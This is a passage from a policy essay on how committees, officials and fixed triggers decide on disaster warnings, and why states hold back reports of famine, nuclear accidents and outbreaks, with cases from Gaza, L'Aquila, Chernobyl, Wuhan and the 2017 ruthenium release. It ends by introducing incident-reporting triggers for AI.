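Requiring separate teams to agree is the best protection against a mistake made by only one of them, which is why IAWN waited for all three orbit centres in 2025. But it also gives each team a veto. If each of three teams would recognise a real threat 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will recognise it only 73% of the time. The veto is most harmful when one party has a stake in the answer, as happened with famine in South Sudan.

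Analysts grade hunger on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which runs from Phase 1, minimal, to Phase 5. The partnership that runs the scale has the same name. Under the definition in a fact sheet from IPC (2024), an area is in famine when it reaches three thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Food | At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food |
| Malnutrition | At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished |
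| Deaths | At least 2 people in every 10,000, or 4 in every 10,000 children under five, die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease |

At the famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day, about 7% of a population would die in a year, so many people have already died by the time an area qualifies. A famine finding is therefore mainly a report of harm, and the lower phases and the IPC's projections serve as the warnings. Reaching one threshold is not enough for a famine finding. In October 2026 child malnutrition was above the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur, Sudan, but IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* describes only a growing risk of famine there.

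A national working group of officials, UN agencies and charities normally has to reach a consensus on each area's classification. In late 2020, more than 100 people took part in South Sudan's analysis. They agreed on 73 counties but not on how many people were in Phase 5 in the other six. Experts from the IPC's global partners reviewed the data and found that some indicators in Pibor county exceeded the famine thresholds. The IPC's Famine Review Committee then concluded that famine was likely in four parts of the county. The government objected to these findings being published without its consent and released its own map, which showed no Phase 5. The IPC published a different map a few days later.

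Buchanan-Smith, Cocking and Sharp (2021), in *Independent Review of the IPC South Sudan*, blame the breakdown partly on poor data and mistrust. They also fault the design, because the IPC wanted an independent finding from a government-led process. Deciding by consensus works only while those two aims do not conflict.

### An expert committee

The Famine Review Committee is a small group of independent specialists in food security, nutrition and mortality. Agencies that follow the IPC's rules do not classify a famine without its review (FEWS NET, 2024). Such a committee can weigh evidence that fits no formula, which is essential in wars where nobody can carry out a proper survey. But outsiders may be unable to tell how much of a finding rests on evidence and how much on the members' judgement. This was the central problem in August 2025, when the committee found famine in Gaza Governorate,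 which includes Gaza City, after four earlier reviews of the territory had found none.

The IPC has two standards of proof for classifying a famine. "Solid evidence" requires clear evidence that an area has reached all three thresholds. "Reasonable evidence" requires clear evidence for two and a reasoned judgement that the area has probably reached the third. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) used the "reasonable evidence" standard because it had no direct evidence on deaths from malnutrition.

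On food, the committee relied mainly on a telephone survey in which 36% of respondents in Gaza Governorate reported very severe hunger. In a second survey, the figure was 12%, below the 20% threshold, according to *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli defence body that oversees aid to Gaza. The committee itself recommended checking whether different organisations had translated the hunger questions into Arabic in the same way.

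The main dispute was about malnutrition. The 30% threshold applies to a measure that compares a child's weight with their height. Nobody had been able to survey Gaza's children this way, so the committee used arm circumference, which health workers had measured at clinics and feeding programmes. The IPC's rules set a lower cutoff of 15% for this measure, but a result above it can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5. Analysts must decide between them from other evidence and how the two measures relate locally. In nine surveys from the Middle East, the median share of children malnourished by weight for height was 1.9 times the median share by arm circumference. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives about 16%, so the committee judged that 15% was the right cutoff for famine.

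Five days after the finding, Israel asked the IPC to retract it, Reuters (2025) reported. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argue that the same surveys give a ratio of about 1.3, which would put the cutoff near 23%. They add that the full July screenings of more than 15,700 children showed a rate of only 12.2% and no rise during the month. They accuse the committee of political bias.

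The IPC Famine Review Committee replied in December with *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). It had used the 15% cutoff in Gaza since March 2024, and in four of its five reviews had not classified malnutrition as Phase 5. The IPC had also told The Jewish Chronicle that earlier famine findings in South Sudan and Sudan used arm circumference. The committee had asked for half-monthly figures for July because a monthly average can hide a rapid change, and clinics were still adding records. It thought the screenings probably understated malnutrition, because staff often left out children already in treatment and many of the children they measured were receiving extra food. It acknowledged that malnourished children may also be more likely to be screened, which would overstate malnutrition.

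This is a good answer to the charge that the committee lowered the threshold to find a famine, but a weaker one on the ratio. The committee says the ratio can be calculated in several ways but does not report the results, which can differ greatly. Suppose three surveys find malnutrition rates of 3%, 6% and 8% by weight, and 3%, 5% and 2% by arm circumference. The ratio of the two medians is 2, but the median of the three surveys' ratios is 1.2.

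The committee estimated that the malnutrition rate in Gaza Governorate was doubling about every four weeks. At that speed it would rise from 15% to 23% in two and a half weeks, so the higher cutoff would mainly have delayed the finding of famine. But if the rate was flat, as Israel maintains, the choice of cutoff could determine whether famine was found at all.

The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the case. By 15 August Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition, and the recent rate was six a day across the whole territory. The famine threshold for 500,000 people is 100 a day. The committee inferred that the true number exceeded the threshold, because many people were dying at home and doctors often recorded another cause, such as a wound that malnutrition had kept from healing. The committee was right that missing records do not show that few people died,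 but that does not establish that deaths were many times the official count. The inference also relied on the malnutrition data, so an error there would have weakened the evidence for two of the three criteria.

Severe hunger in Gaza was well documented, and the IPC's rules allowed the committee to find famine on this evidence, but it remains uncertain whether the area had reached all three thresholds. Part of the dispute was about how much proof to require when one party to a war controls access to the evidence. Alex de Waal, a famine specialist, told the BBC that Israel prevented humanitarian data collection and then complained about the quality of the data. If only a full survey could establish famine, a government could avoid the finding by keeping surveyors out. The committee still faced this problem in North Gaza, which it left unclassified for lack of evidence even though it judged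 conditions there to be similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse.

A UNICEF-led survey in 2026 revived the argument by finding low child malnutrition in Gaza. Zlochin (2026), in *How a United Nations study shatters the Gaza starvation narrative*, argues that the survey undermines the main case for the 2025 finding. Lee, in *No, UNICEF report does not contradict Gaza famine declaration*, replies that it took place almost a year later. Lee's objection holds for the malnutrition rate, which can fall within months once food arrives. By July 2026 the IPC itself reported an improvement, according to AP's *Famine has ended in Gaza. But the gains are fragile* (2026). The ratio between the two measures probably changes more slowly, so a survey of Gaza's children that used both could still help settle that part of the dispute.

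### One accountable official

When experts are divided, a single official can still act quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. The clearest example is Tedros's decision to declare mpox an emergency against the view of most of his committee. But an official may also want to keep people calm, and may use the scientists' authority to do so.

By March 2009, small earthquakes had continued for months in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local technician was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas, a method seismologists do not consider reliable. Italy's civil protection department called its commission on major risks to a meeting in the city on 31 March. In a phone call that police intercepted, the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

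Before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger, because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was wrong. At the meeting, scientists said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule one out. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some of the dead later testified that their families used to spend the night outdoors after a tremor, and that the official reassurance had persuaded them to stay indoors.

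In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that the court was punishing the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake, but the judge said their offence was a superficial assessment of the risk. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The courts thus found the scientists' advice defensible but not the official's public statement.

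An evacuation order would probably have been a mistake, given what was known at the time. The small shocks had raised the chance of a strong earthquake many times over, but later calculations still put it well below 1% for the days ahead. Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi concluded in 2010 that evacuations in such cases are rarely worth their cost. A night in the car disrupts a family much less than an evacuation disrupts a city, so a family's threshold for acting can be far lower. De Bernardinis announced that there was no danger. If officials had instead said that the risk was small but higher than usual, people in weak buildings could have decided for themselves whether to sleep in their cars.

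### A trigger fixed in advance

An automatic trigger settles the decision before a crisis, so there is no decision-maker to lobby once the crisis begins. Those who agree to the trigger can argue about values in advance, while they have time and do not know who will gain. The World Bank tried this with the pandemic bonds it sold in 2017, which were meant to provide money to poor countries when an epidemic struck. The bonds paid investors a high rate of interest, but investors would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. Together with related contracts, the bonds provided up to $425 million of cover.

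For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak;
- deaths had reached a set number, starting at 250 for the smallest payment;
- at least 20 people had died in a second country;
- the number of cases was still growing.

The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because of the rule about a second country: only a handful of the deaths were in Uganda. For COVID-19, the 12-week wait alone ruled out any payment before late March 2020. The outbreak met all the conditions on 31 March, and the firm checking them confirmed this on 17 April, 11 weeks after WHO had declared an emergency. The Bank then shared about $196 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, among 64 countries, roughly $3 million each. It later dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

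The wait protected investors from paying for outbreaks that soon faded, which kept the coverage affordable. But an epidemic that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks, so the money could arrive too late to do the most good. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were a poor use of money that could have strengthened disease surveillance.

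These delays came from the choice of trigger, not from automatic payment itself. The Pacific island states' tsunami insurance, for instance, pays out on a threat message, before any wave has arrived. A similar contract for epidemics would pay out earlier and more often, and so cost more. A fixed trigger is most useful where its designers can foresee the form the hazard will take and find a measurement that changes before the damage is done. It also needs an override for cases they did not foresee, so an official or committee would still decide those exceptions.

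### How scientists settle on a volcano alert level

In practice these procedures overlap. The scientists who set volcano alert levels, for example, act more like a committee, even though the levels look like triggers. The geographer Carina Fearnley interviewed staff at the US Geological Survey's five volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009, soon after the agency had adopted a single scale with four levels: normal, advisory, watch and warning. She found that staff often struggled to work out what a volcano was doing, and that they negotiated the alert level, considering the likely effects on local people, businesses and air traffic as well as the readings.

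In 1982 the US Geological Survey published a notice of possible volcanic hazards near Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in California. No eruption followed, but tourism and house prices fell, and many residents blamed the scientists.

The scale's wording also leaves room for this kind of judgement. An eruption in progress can rate only a "watch" if it poses "limited hazards", and scientists cannot decide what is limited without considering who lives nearby. This makes the alert more useful to people in the area, who care more about an eruption's consequences than about the volcanic activity itself. But when the level stays the same, people cannot tell whether the volcano is quiet or staff were worried about the reaction to a change. Observatories can reduce this problem by publishing a separate account of the volcano's activity and what might happen next, so that a mayor or an airline can apply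 a different threshold to the same facts.

### When no single probability is defensible

Sometimes experts cannot agree on a probability, or the chance that their model is wrong is greater than the probability it gives. Averaging their estimates still requires choosing a method. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 2% and another at 0.02%, the ordinary average is about 1%, but the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.2%. With an alert threshold of 0.5%, only the ordinary average would trigger an alert.

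Reporting the range is more honest. If all of it lies on one side of the threshold, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the range includes the threshold, officials need a further rule. Suppose a response costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, so the threshold is 1%. Credible estimates run from 0.1% to 1.5%. The table gives the average cost of each choice at the two ends of the range. "Regret" is how much more a choice costs than the better one.

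| Choice | Cost at 0.1% | Cost at 1.5% | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Officials should respond if they want to minimize the largest possible loss, but do nothing if they want to minimize their largest possible regret. The evidence is the same in both cases, so choosing between these rules is a judgement about how much to fear the worst outcome.

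Worst-case rules also give great power to whoever sets the upper end of the range. Raising it from 0.9% to 1.1% would trigger action in this example, and data alone cannot show which outlying estimates are credible enough to include. The IPC faces this problem with its "risk of famine" statements, which describe a worst case that has a realistic chance of happening but is not the most likely outcome. It made one about displaced people around Baidoa, in Somalia, and IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) reports in November that the risk was receding. Such statements give aid agencies time to prepare. But the threshold for "realistic" has no numerical value, so outsiders cannot easily check whether analysts apply it the same way in every country.

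Precaution is a third approach. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is useful because it stops people from demanding proof before they take any step. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle give no guidance when the response is also dangerous, because they then forbid both acting and waiting. This problem is most extreme in missile warning. Someone still has to decide which damage counts as serious, which measures are cost-effective and who has to prove their case.

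Ranges, worst-case rules and precaution therefore all move the value judgement elsewhere, which can still be an improvement if the judgement becomes more visible. If a government announces in advance that it will act on the highest estimate from any of its three advisory teams, voters can see and criticise that choice more easily than an adviser's quiet decision to round a probability up.

### Publishing dissent

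The recipients of a warning have different thresholds for acting, which is a good reason to tell them when experts disagree. If most of a committee puts the chance of an epidemic at 1% and a minority at 10%, a country with weak hospitals may sensibly prepare for the higher figure. Publishing dissent also makes it harder to pass off a value judgement as a scientific finding. In L'Aquila, the minutes recording that scientists could not rule out a large earthquake became public only after the earthquake.

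But publishing disagreements gives every interested party an expert to quote. Committee members may also become more guarded if they expect attacks by name, and people with minutes to leave a beach need one clear instruction. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues report that the aid response in South Sudan, where two conflicting maps were produced, was widely seen as too little and too late, but that the lack of a clear finding was only one of several causes. Some donors gave more money because of the "famine likely" classification that the government had rejected. If the IPC had suppressed it to preserve a consensus, those donors would have had less reason to give more.

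The best compromise is probably to issue one decision and publish the disagreement behind it, without names if members are at risk. The account should state which facts members disputed, the range of their probability estimates and how many would have chosen a different threshold. It can accompany the decision for slow hazards such as famine, but after a tsunami or missile warning it has to wait until the danger has passed.

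## The duty to notify, and why states hold information back

The government with the best evidence of a threat often has the most to lose by releasing it, so experts may never see that evidence. When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) estimated that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and lost work.

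Treaties try to overcome this reluctance with a *duty to notify*, an obligation to tell other states or an international body about a dangerous event. Such a duty covers only what a government already knows. It does not by itself include:

- a duty to investigate, which means looking for the hazard in the first place;
- a duty to share raw data, such as virus samples or instrument readings, so that others can make their own assessment;
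- a duty to let others verify the report, for example by admitting foreign experts.

In the SARS epidemic, months passed between local detection, notification to WHO and WHO's own confirmation of the cause. Health officials in Guangdong province told Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until early February 2003. Chinese scientists found evidence of a new coronavirus that month. WHO's teams could not visit Guangdong until early April, and WHO scientists did not confirm the cause themselves until mid-April.

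### When a state gains by reporting

Malani and Laxminarayan treat reporting as a trade-off between the sanctions that trading partners impose and the medical help that could stop an outbreak from growing. Their basic model leaves out the chance that others will discover a hidden outbreak. With that chance included, a self-interested state reports when

R − H < q × K.

A state that reports an event loses R, mostly in trade and tourism, and gains help worth H. A state that conceals the event loses K if others find out, which happens with probability q. If R is 10, H is 2 and K is 20, reporting leaves the state 8 worse off, and concealment leaves it 20q worse off on average. The state therefore reports only if the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. A company deciding whether to tell a regulator about an accident, including one involving AI, faces much the same comparison.

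Changing one figure at a time gives a rough idea of what different remedies could achieve:

| Change | Chance of discovery above which the state reports |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Help worth 6 instead of 2 | 20% |
| Reporting penalty of 5 instead of 10 | 15% |
| Concealment penalty of 40 instead of 20 | 20% |
| Concealment penalty of 6 instead of 20 | Never reports |

With a concealment penalty of 6, even certain discovery costs less than reporting.

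Trading partners that suspect an outbreak sometimes impose restrictions on a country even if it has reported nothing, which makes silence less attractive. If a silent state loses 3 units from suspicion alone, it would report once the chance of discovery reaches 25%, rather than 40%.

Better diagnostic tests can discourage governments from reporting outbreaks. A more reliable test makes a report more convincing, so trading partners react more harshly, and they also worry less about countries that report nothing. If the penalty for reporting rises from 10 to 14, the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile rises to 60%. The government then also has less reason to pay for surveillance. Malani and Laxminarayan conclude more cautiously in the published version of their model, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), that better detection may not increase disclosure.

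States also deal with one another repeatedly, and if a government hides one outbreak, others may not believe its next denial. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) models reporting as a game, in which countries are more willing to report truthfully when they play indefinitely than when they play once.

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker that knows what has happened. In both Chernobyl and Wuhan, that assumption was doubtful.

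### Chernobyl, 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at about 1:30 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident at 9 p.m. on 28 April, almost 68 hours later.

By then Sweden had found the fallout. On the morning of 28 April, a monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactivity on workers arriving for their shift. Defence researchers established that the fallout came from a reactor and not a bomb, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*. Wind calculations pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, and suspicion first fell on a Lithuanian plant much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl. Schmemann's *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* reports that a Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies, and all said they had no explanation.

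The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed what to say that same day. According to the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), Mikhail Gorbachev called for a quick statement, and Anatoly Dobrynin remarked that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. In the model's terms, he was saying that q was close to 1. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic. Nobody in the record mentions the Swedish enquiries, so it is unclear whether they prompted the announcement.

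The Politburo knew far more than it published. It had heard that about 130 people had radiation poisoning, that the reactor was lost and that the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before. The four-sentence statement said that an accident had damaged a reactor, measures were under way, victims were receiving aid and the government had set up a commission. The next day, the leaders heard that the situation was "catastrophic", according to one leader's notes, *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986).

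The model predicts an immediate report if discovery was so likely. Soviet leaders may have thought they could avoid discovery, since the Soviet Union had kept earlier accidents secret, including a large one near Kyshtym in the Urals in 1957. They may also have learned late how serious the accident was. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov told the Politburo that the information on the first day had been "more or less calm", and that officials who flew to the site had found the situation more complicated.

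Secrecy also delayed foreign help. After the announcement, Soviet officials asked a Swedish expert how to put out a reactor fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster*. Moscow declined President Reagan's offer of assistance but invited an American specialist in bone-marrow transplants (Gwertzman 1986, *Fire in Reactor May Be Out, New U.S. Pictures Indicate*).

### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

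The first information from Wuhan also came out without the government's consent. On 30 December 2019 the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies appeared online the same day. The commission announced the cases publicly on 31 December, and China sent WHO details on 3 January. Meanwhile police reprimanded people who had passed on the news, among them Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned his colleagues.

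The leak made it pointless to hide the outbreak, but officials could still withhold what they were learning about it. Government laboratories had sequenced the virus by 3 January. A team under the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen made the sequence public on 11 January without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

On 14 January China's health minister told provincial officials privately that they faced their most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents the Associated Press obtained. Officials did not publicly confirm transmission between people until 20 January. China had notified WHO fairly quickly once the news was out, but data that other countries needed for their own risk assessments came more than a week late.

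How far national leaders directed this is still disputed. Wuhan's mayor said on television that, as a local official, he needed authorisation to disclose information. A state's duty to notify has little effect if local officials expect to be punished for reporting bad news but not for withholding it.

### The 1986 Convention on Early Notification

In April 1986 no worldwide treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. Governments adopted one exactly five months after the explosion, and it now has more than 120 parties. Under the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which reproduces the treaty, a state must notify others when all of these conditions hold:

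- an accident involves a reactor, a fuel or waste facility, or another activity on the treaty's list;
- a release of radioactive material has occurred or is likely;
- the material has crossed a border or may do so;
- it could matter for radiological safety in another state.

Because of the words "likely" and "may", the duty to notify applies before harm occurs. Under this wording, the Soviet Union would have had to notify other states well before anyone in Sweden measured the fallout.

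The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send them the information needed to protect people, including the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective measures it has taken. The IAEA passes the notification on to other states. Every party must name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

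Much still depends on the judgement of the state where the accident happened. The treaty sets no deadline in hours and no radiation dose above which a release counts as significant. The state has to send only the information it has at the time, and it may ask recipients to keep details confidential. The treaty does not give the IAEA the power to declare that an accident has occurred or to inspect the site. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins.

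Nuclear weapons are not on the list either, but states may voluntarily report accidents that the list does not cover, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would.

The European Union's system, created in 1987, requires a member to notify the others when it intends to take measures to protect its own population from a nuclear accident. Outsiders can check this trigger more easily because an evacuation is hard to hide, but a government that plans no such measures does not meet it. The two rules therefore work better together than either does alone.

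### Fukushima and the severity scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates how serious an event is, but its levels do not determine when a state must notify others. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Scale* explains that INES gives governments, the industry and the public a common understanding of events. The commission does not require plant operators to use INES when they notify anyone off site.

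The Fukushima Daiichi accident shows why such a scale would make a poor trigger. A tsunami struck the plant on 11 March 2011, and the next day the authorities ordered people within 20 km to leave. Japan's regulator at first rated three of the reactors separately at level 5, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7*. On 12 April, a month after the evacuation order, the regulator treated them as a single event and raised the provisional rating to 7, the same level as Chernobyl.

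Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes Fukushima's higher rating to new data on how much radiation had escaped. The plant had not become more dangerous. A country that waited for level 7 before acting would have lost a month. Level 7 also covers a wide range of releases. Japan's economy ministry, METI, estimated in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating* (2011) that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radiation as Chernobyl, which was also rated level 7.

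A state rates its own accidents, too. When the IAEA (2011) reported Fukushima's new level, it was confirming a rating that Japan had submitted.

### Outside detection and the ruthenium cloud of 2017

Independent measurements are the most direct remedy for concealment because they raise q without the state's cooperation. They work best for radioactivity, because it drifts across borders and laboratories can identify it in minute amounts.

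On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told an informal network of European scientists that it had found radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air. The network, called the Ring of Five, had grown from five countries to 22. Laboratories in three more countries reported ruthenium-106 that day. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues later assembled more than 1,100 air measurements in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. The levels were harmless, but the estimated release, 250 terabecquerels, was very large for a modern accident at a nuclear plant.

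On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 European member states for data and possible sources. All of them sent data, and none declared an accident. Russia's weather service said in November that it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September, but the Mayak nuclear complex there denied being the source. Russian officials suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up on re-entry.

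Masson and colleagues give good reasons to reject that explanation. Ruthenium levels were lower on mountains than in nearby valleys, the reverse of what a burning satellite would produce. No space organisation had lost a satellite. Some samples also contained ruthenium-103, half of which decays in 39 days, so it could not have come from an old power source in orbit. The absence of other radioactive substances ruled out a reactor accident and pointed to a plant that reprocesses used fuel. Air that reached Romania on 30 September had passed close to Mayak around 25 September.

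There is strong evidence that the 2017 ruthenium release came from the southern Urals. Mayak is the most plausible source, although there were too few soil samples from around the site to confirm this. An international commission met twice in 2018 but did not identify the origin. In 2020 *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* noted that no country had accepted responsibility. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has always maintained that no incident occurred at any of its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

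Detecting the cloud was much easier than getting anyone to admit responsibility for it. In the model, q must therefore be the chance that others identify the responsible state convincingly enough to penalise it. The penalty, K, must also be large, but nobody imposed a serious one over harmless traces. The 1986 Convention offered little leverage because, even if a Russian plant was the source, Russia could have argued that the release was never significant for safety abroad.

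Disease is harder to detect from outside, because infections are harder to trace to their source than fallout. News reports, online messages and travellers still help. According to *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, unofficial reports prompted most of WHO's outbreak investigations at the time. But these reports often lack the detail responders need, and false rumours can lead to unjustified sanctions. Poor countries suffer most because they have the least capacity to disprove rumours.

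### South Africa and the penalty for prompt reporting

South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, about two weeks after a laboratory collected the earliest known sample. WHO named it Omicron on 26 November. By then Britain had stopped flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed travel restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting variants.

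The bans came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch tests later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month.

The model can explain why South Africa reported despite the likely penalty. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant, so silence would have gained it a few days at most. But this explanation may give too little credit to the South African scientists, who had published their findings openly throughout the pandemic. It is hard to tell whether the bans made other governments slower to report later variants, since nobody can count unsent reports.

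*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces the protection of states from such penalties to the first international sanitary conference, in 1851, which began a system combining prompt notification with limits on measures that harm trade. The modern health regulations contain a version of this bargain, but WHO cannot punish governments that break it.

Restrictions sometimes do slow a disease, so a government has a real reason to impose them and little reason to consider how its decision will affect the next country's willingness to report. Much of the loss also comes from private choices, such as tourists deciding not to travel, which no treaty can prevent. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, and tourism later fell across Africa after an Ebola outbreak,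 even in countries without the disease.

A more realistic aim is to penalise early reports less than late ones. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* describes a model in which sanctions depend on the size of an outbreak when the state reports it, so a state that delays risks heavier sanctions. Governments would have to commit to this in advance, because in a crisis each would be tempted to close its border anyway. Compensating the reporting state would also reduce R, but someone would have to pay for it.

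### Indonesia's samples and shared benefits

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia openly stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Health minister Siti Fadilah Supari objected that poor countries supplied the viruses and then could not afford the vaccines made from them.

Indonesia kept reporting human cases but withheld the material that scientists needed to check whether the virus was changing. Its government was bargaining over the benefit of sharing (H), so a higher chance of discovery would not have changed its position.

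The refusal put other countries at risk, but it led to better terms. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework under which manufacturers that use its influenza network contribute money and promise a share of their vaccines, medicines or other benefits. The framework covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 would extend a similar exchange to other diseases.

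The best statistical evidence that such benefits affect reporting comes from meningitis. After an outbreak in Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated in 1988, which gave African governments a reason not to report cases. In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidised vaccines to countries that could show they had an epidemic. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports from 54 African countries before and after both changes.

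Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule and rose by 6.2 points a year once vaccines were available. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes. The fall was steepest in countries outside the "meningitis belt", where outbreaks were historically smaller and a claim of no cases was more believable. This fits the model, since those countries were less likely to be caught concealing cases.

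The evidence is stronger for the reward than for the penalty. With measles as a direct comparison, the annual fall shrank to 3.4 points and was only weakly significant, while the rise grew slightly to 6.6 points. WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that their data cannot prove causation.

Rewards can also distort reports. When agencies have to ration help, local officials may exaggerate or time their requests to get more of it. Saak and Hennessy's *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies* examines this problem. Requiring laboratory evidence reduces the risk but takes time. Vaccines and treatment are safer rewards than cash because they are worth little to a country without an outbreak.

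### Confidential channels

A government may report sooner if the news does not immediately become public. If confidentiality cut the reporting penalty from 10 to 4, the state in the earlier example would report whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 10%. Experts could then check the signal before markets and travellers reacted to it.

The Ring of Five shows how quickly a trusted technical channel can work. Its laboratories exchanged results on the first day of the ruthenium episode, two days before national authorities began publishing notices. But these scientists were reporting a substance that had blown in from elsewhere, not admitting to an accident, so the episode is weak evidence that a government would admit to one more readily in private.

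Confidentiality also prevents neighbours outside the channel from preparing for the danger, and a leak can make a cautious delay look like a cover-up. A confidential notification is therefore most useful with a short time limit, after which the recipient may warn others if the danger has not passed.

### No-blame reporting

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

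The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share reports of aviation near misses. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

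The system has collected well over a million reports, which is strong evidence that people will disclose mistakes when it is safe for them to do so. Its effect on accidents is harder to measure because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and did not report it.

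States already exchange lessons from nuclear events in a similar way. The IAEA (2024) describes a joint system with the Nuclear Energy Agency for facilities that make or process nuclear fuel, and other systems for power plants and research reactors. These systems help operators avoid repeating a failure, but they do not replace urgent notification of countries downwind.

No-blame rules are harder to apply to states than to pilots. A regulator can waive its own fine but cannot stop other countries from closing their borders, and a state with a large outbreak or a damaged reactor cannot remain anonymous. Immunity for deliberate concealment would also reduce K, which would make silence more attractive.

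The aviation model works better within a country than between countries, because the first person to see the danger is usually a doctor, an engineer or a plant operator. A government can promise not to punish these people for reporting in good faith, and can let them report to a national body without their superiors' permission. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, had neither protection when he warned his colleagues.

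## Which AI events should be reported: triggers in law and in proposals

A duty to notify needs a list of the events that trigger it. States wrote such lists for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl and for disease after SARS. Lawmakers have had no comparable AI disaster to learn from, and most of the triggers they have chosen for AI apply only after someone has been hurt.

### Hazards, near misses and dangerous capabilities

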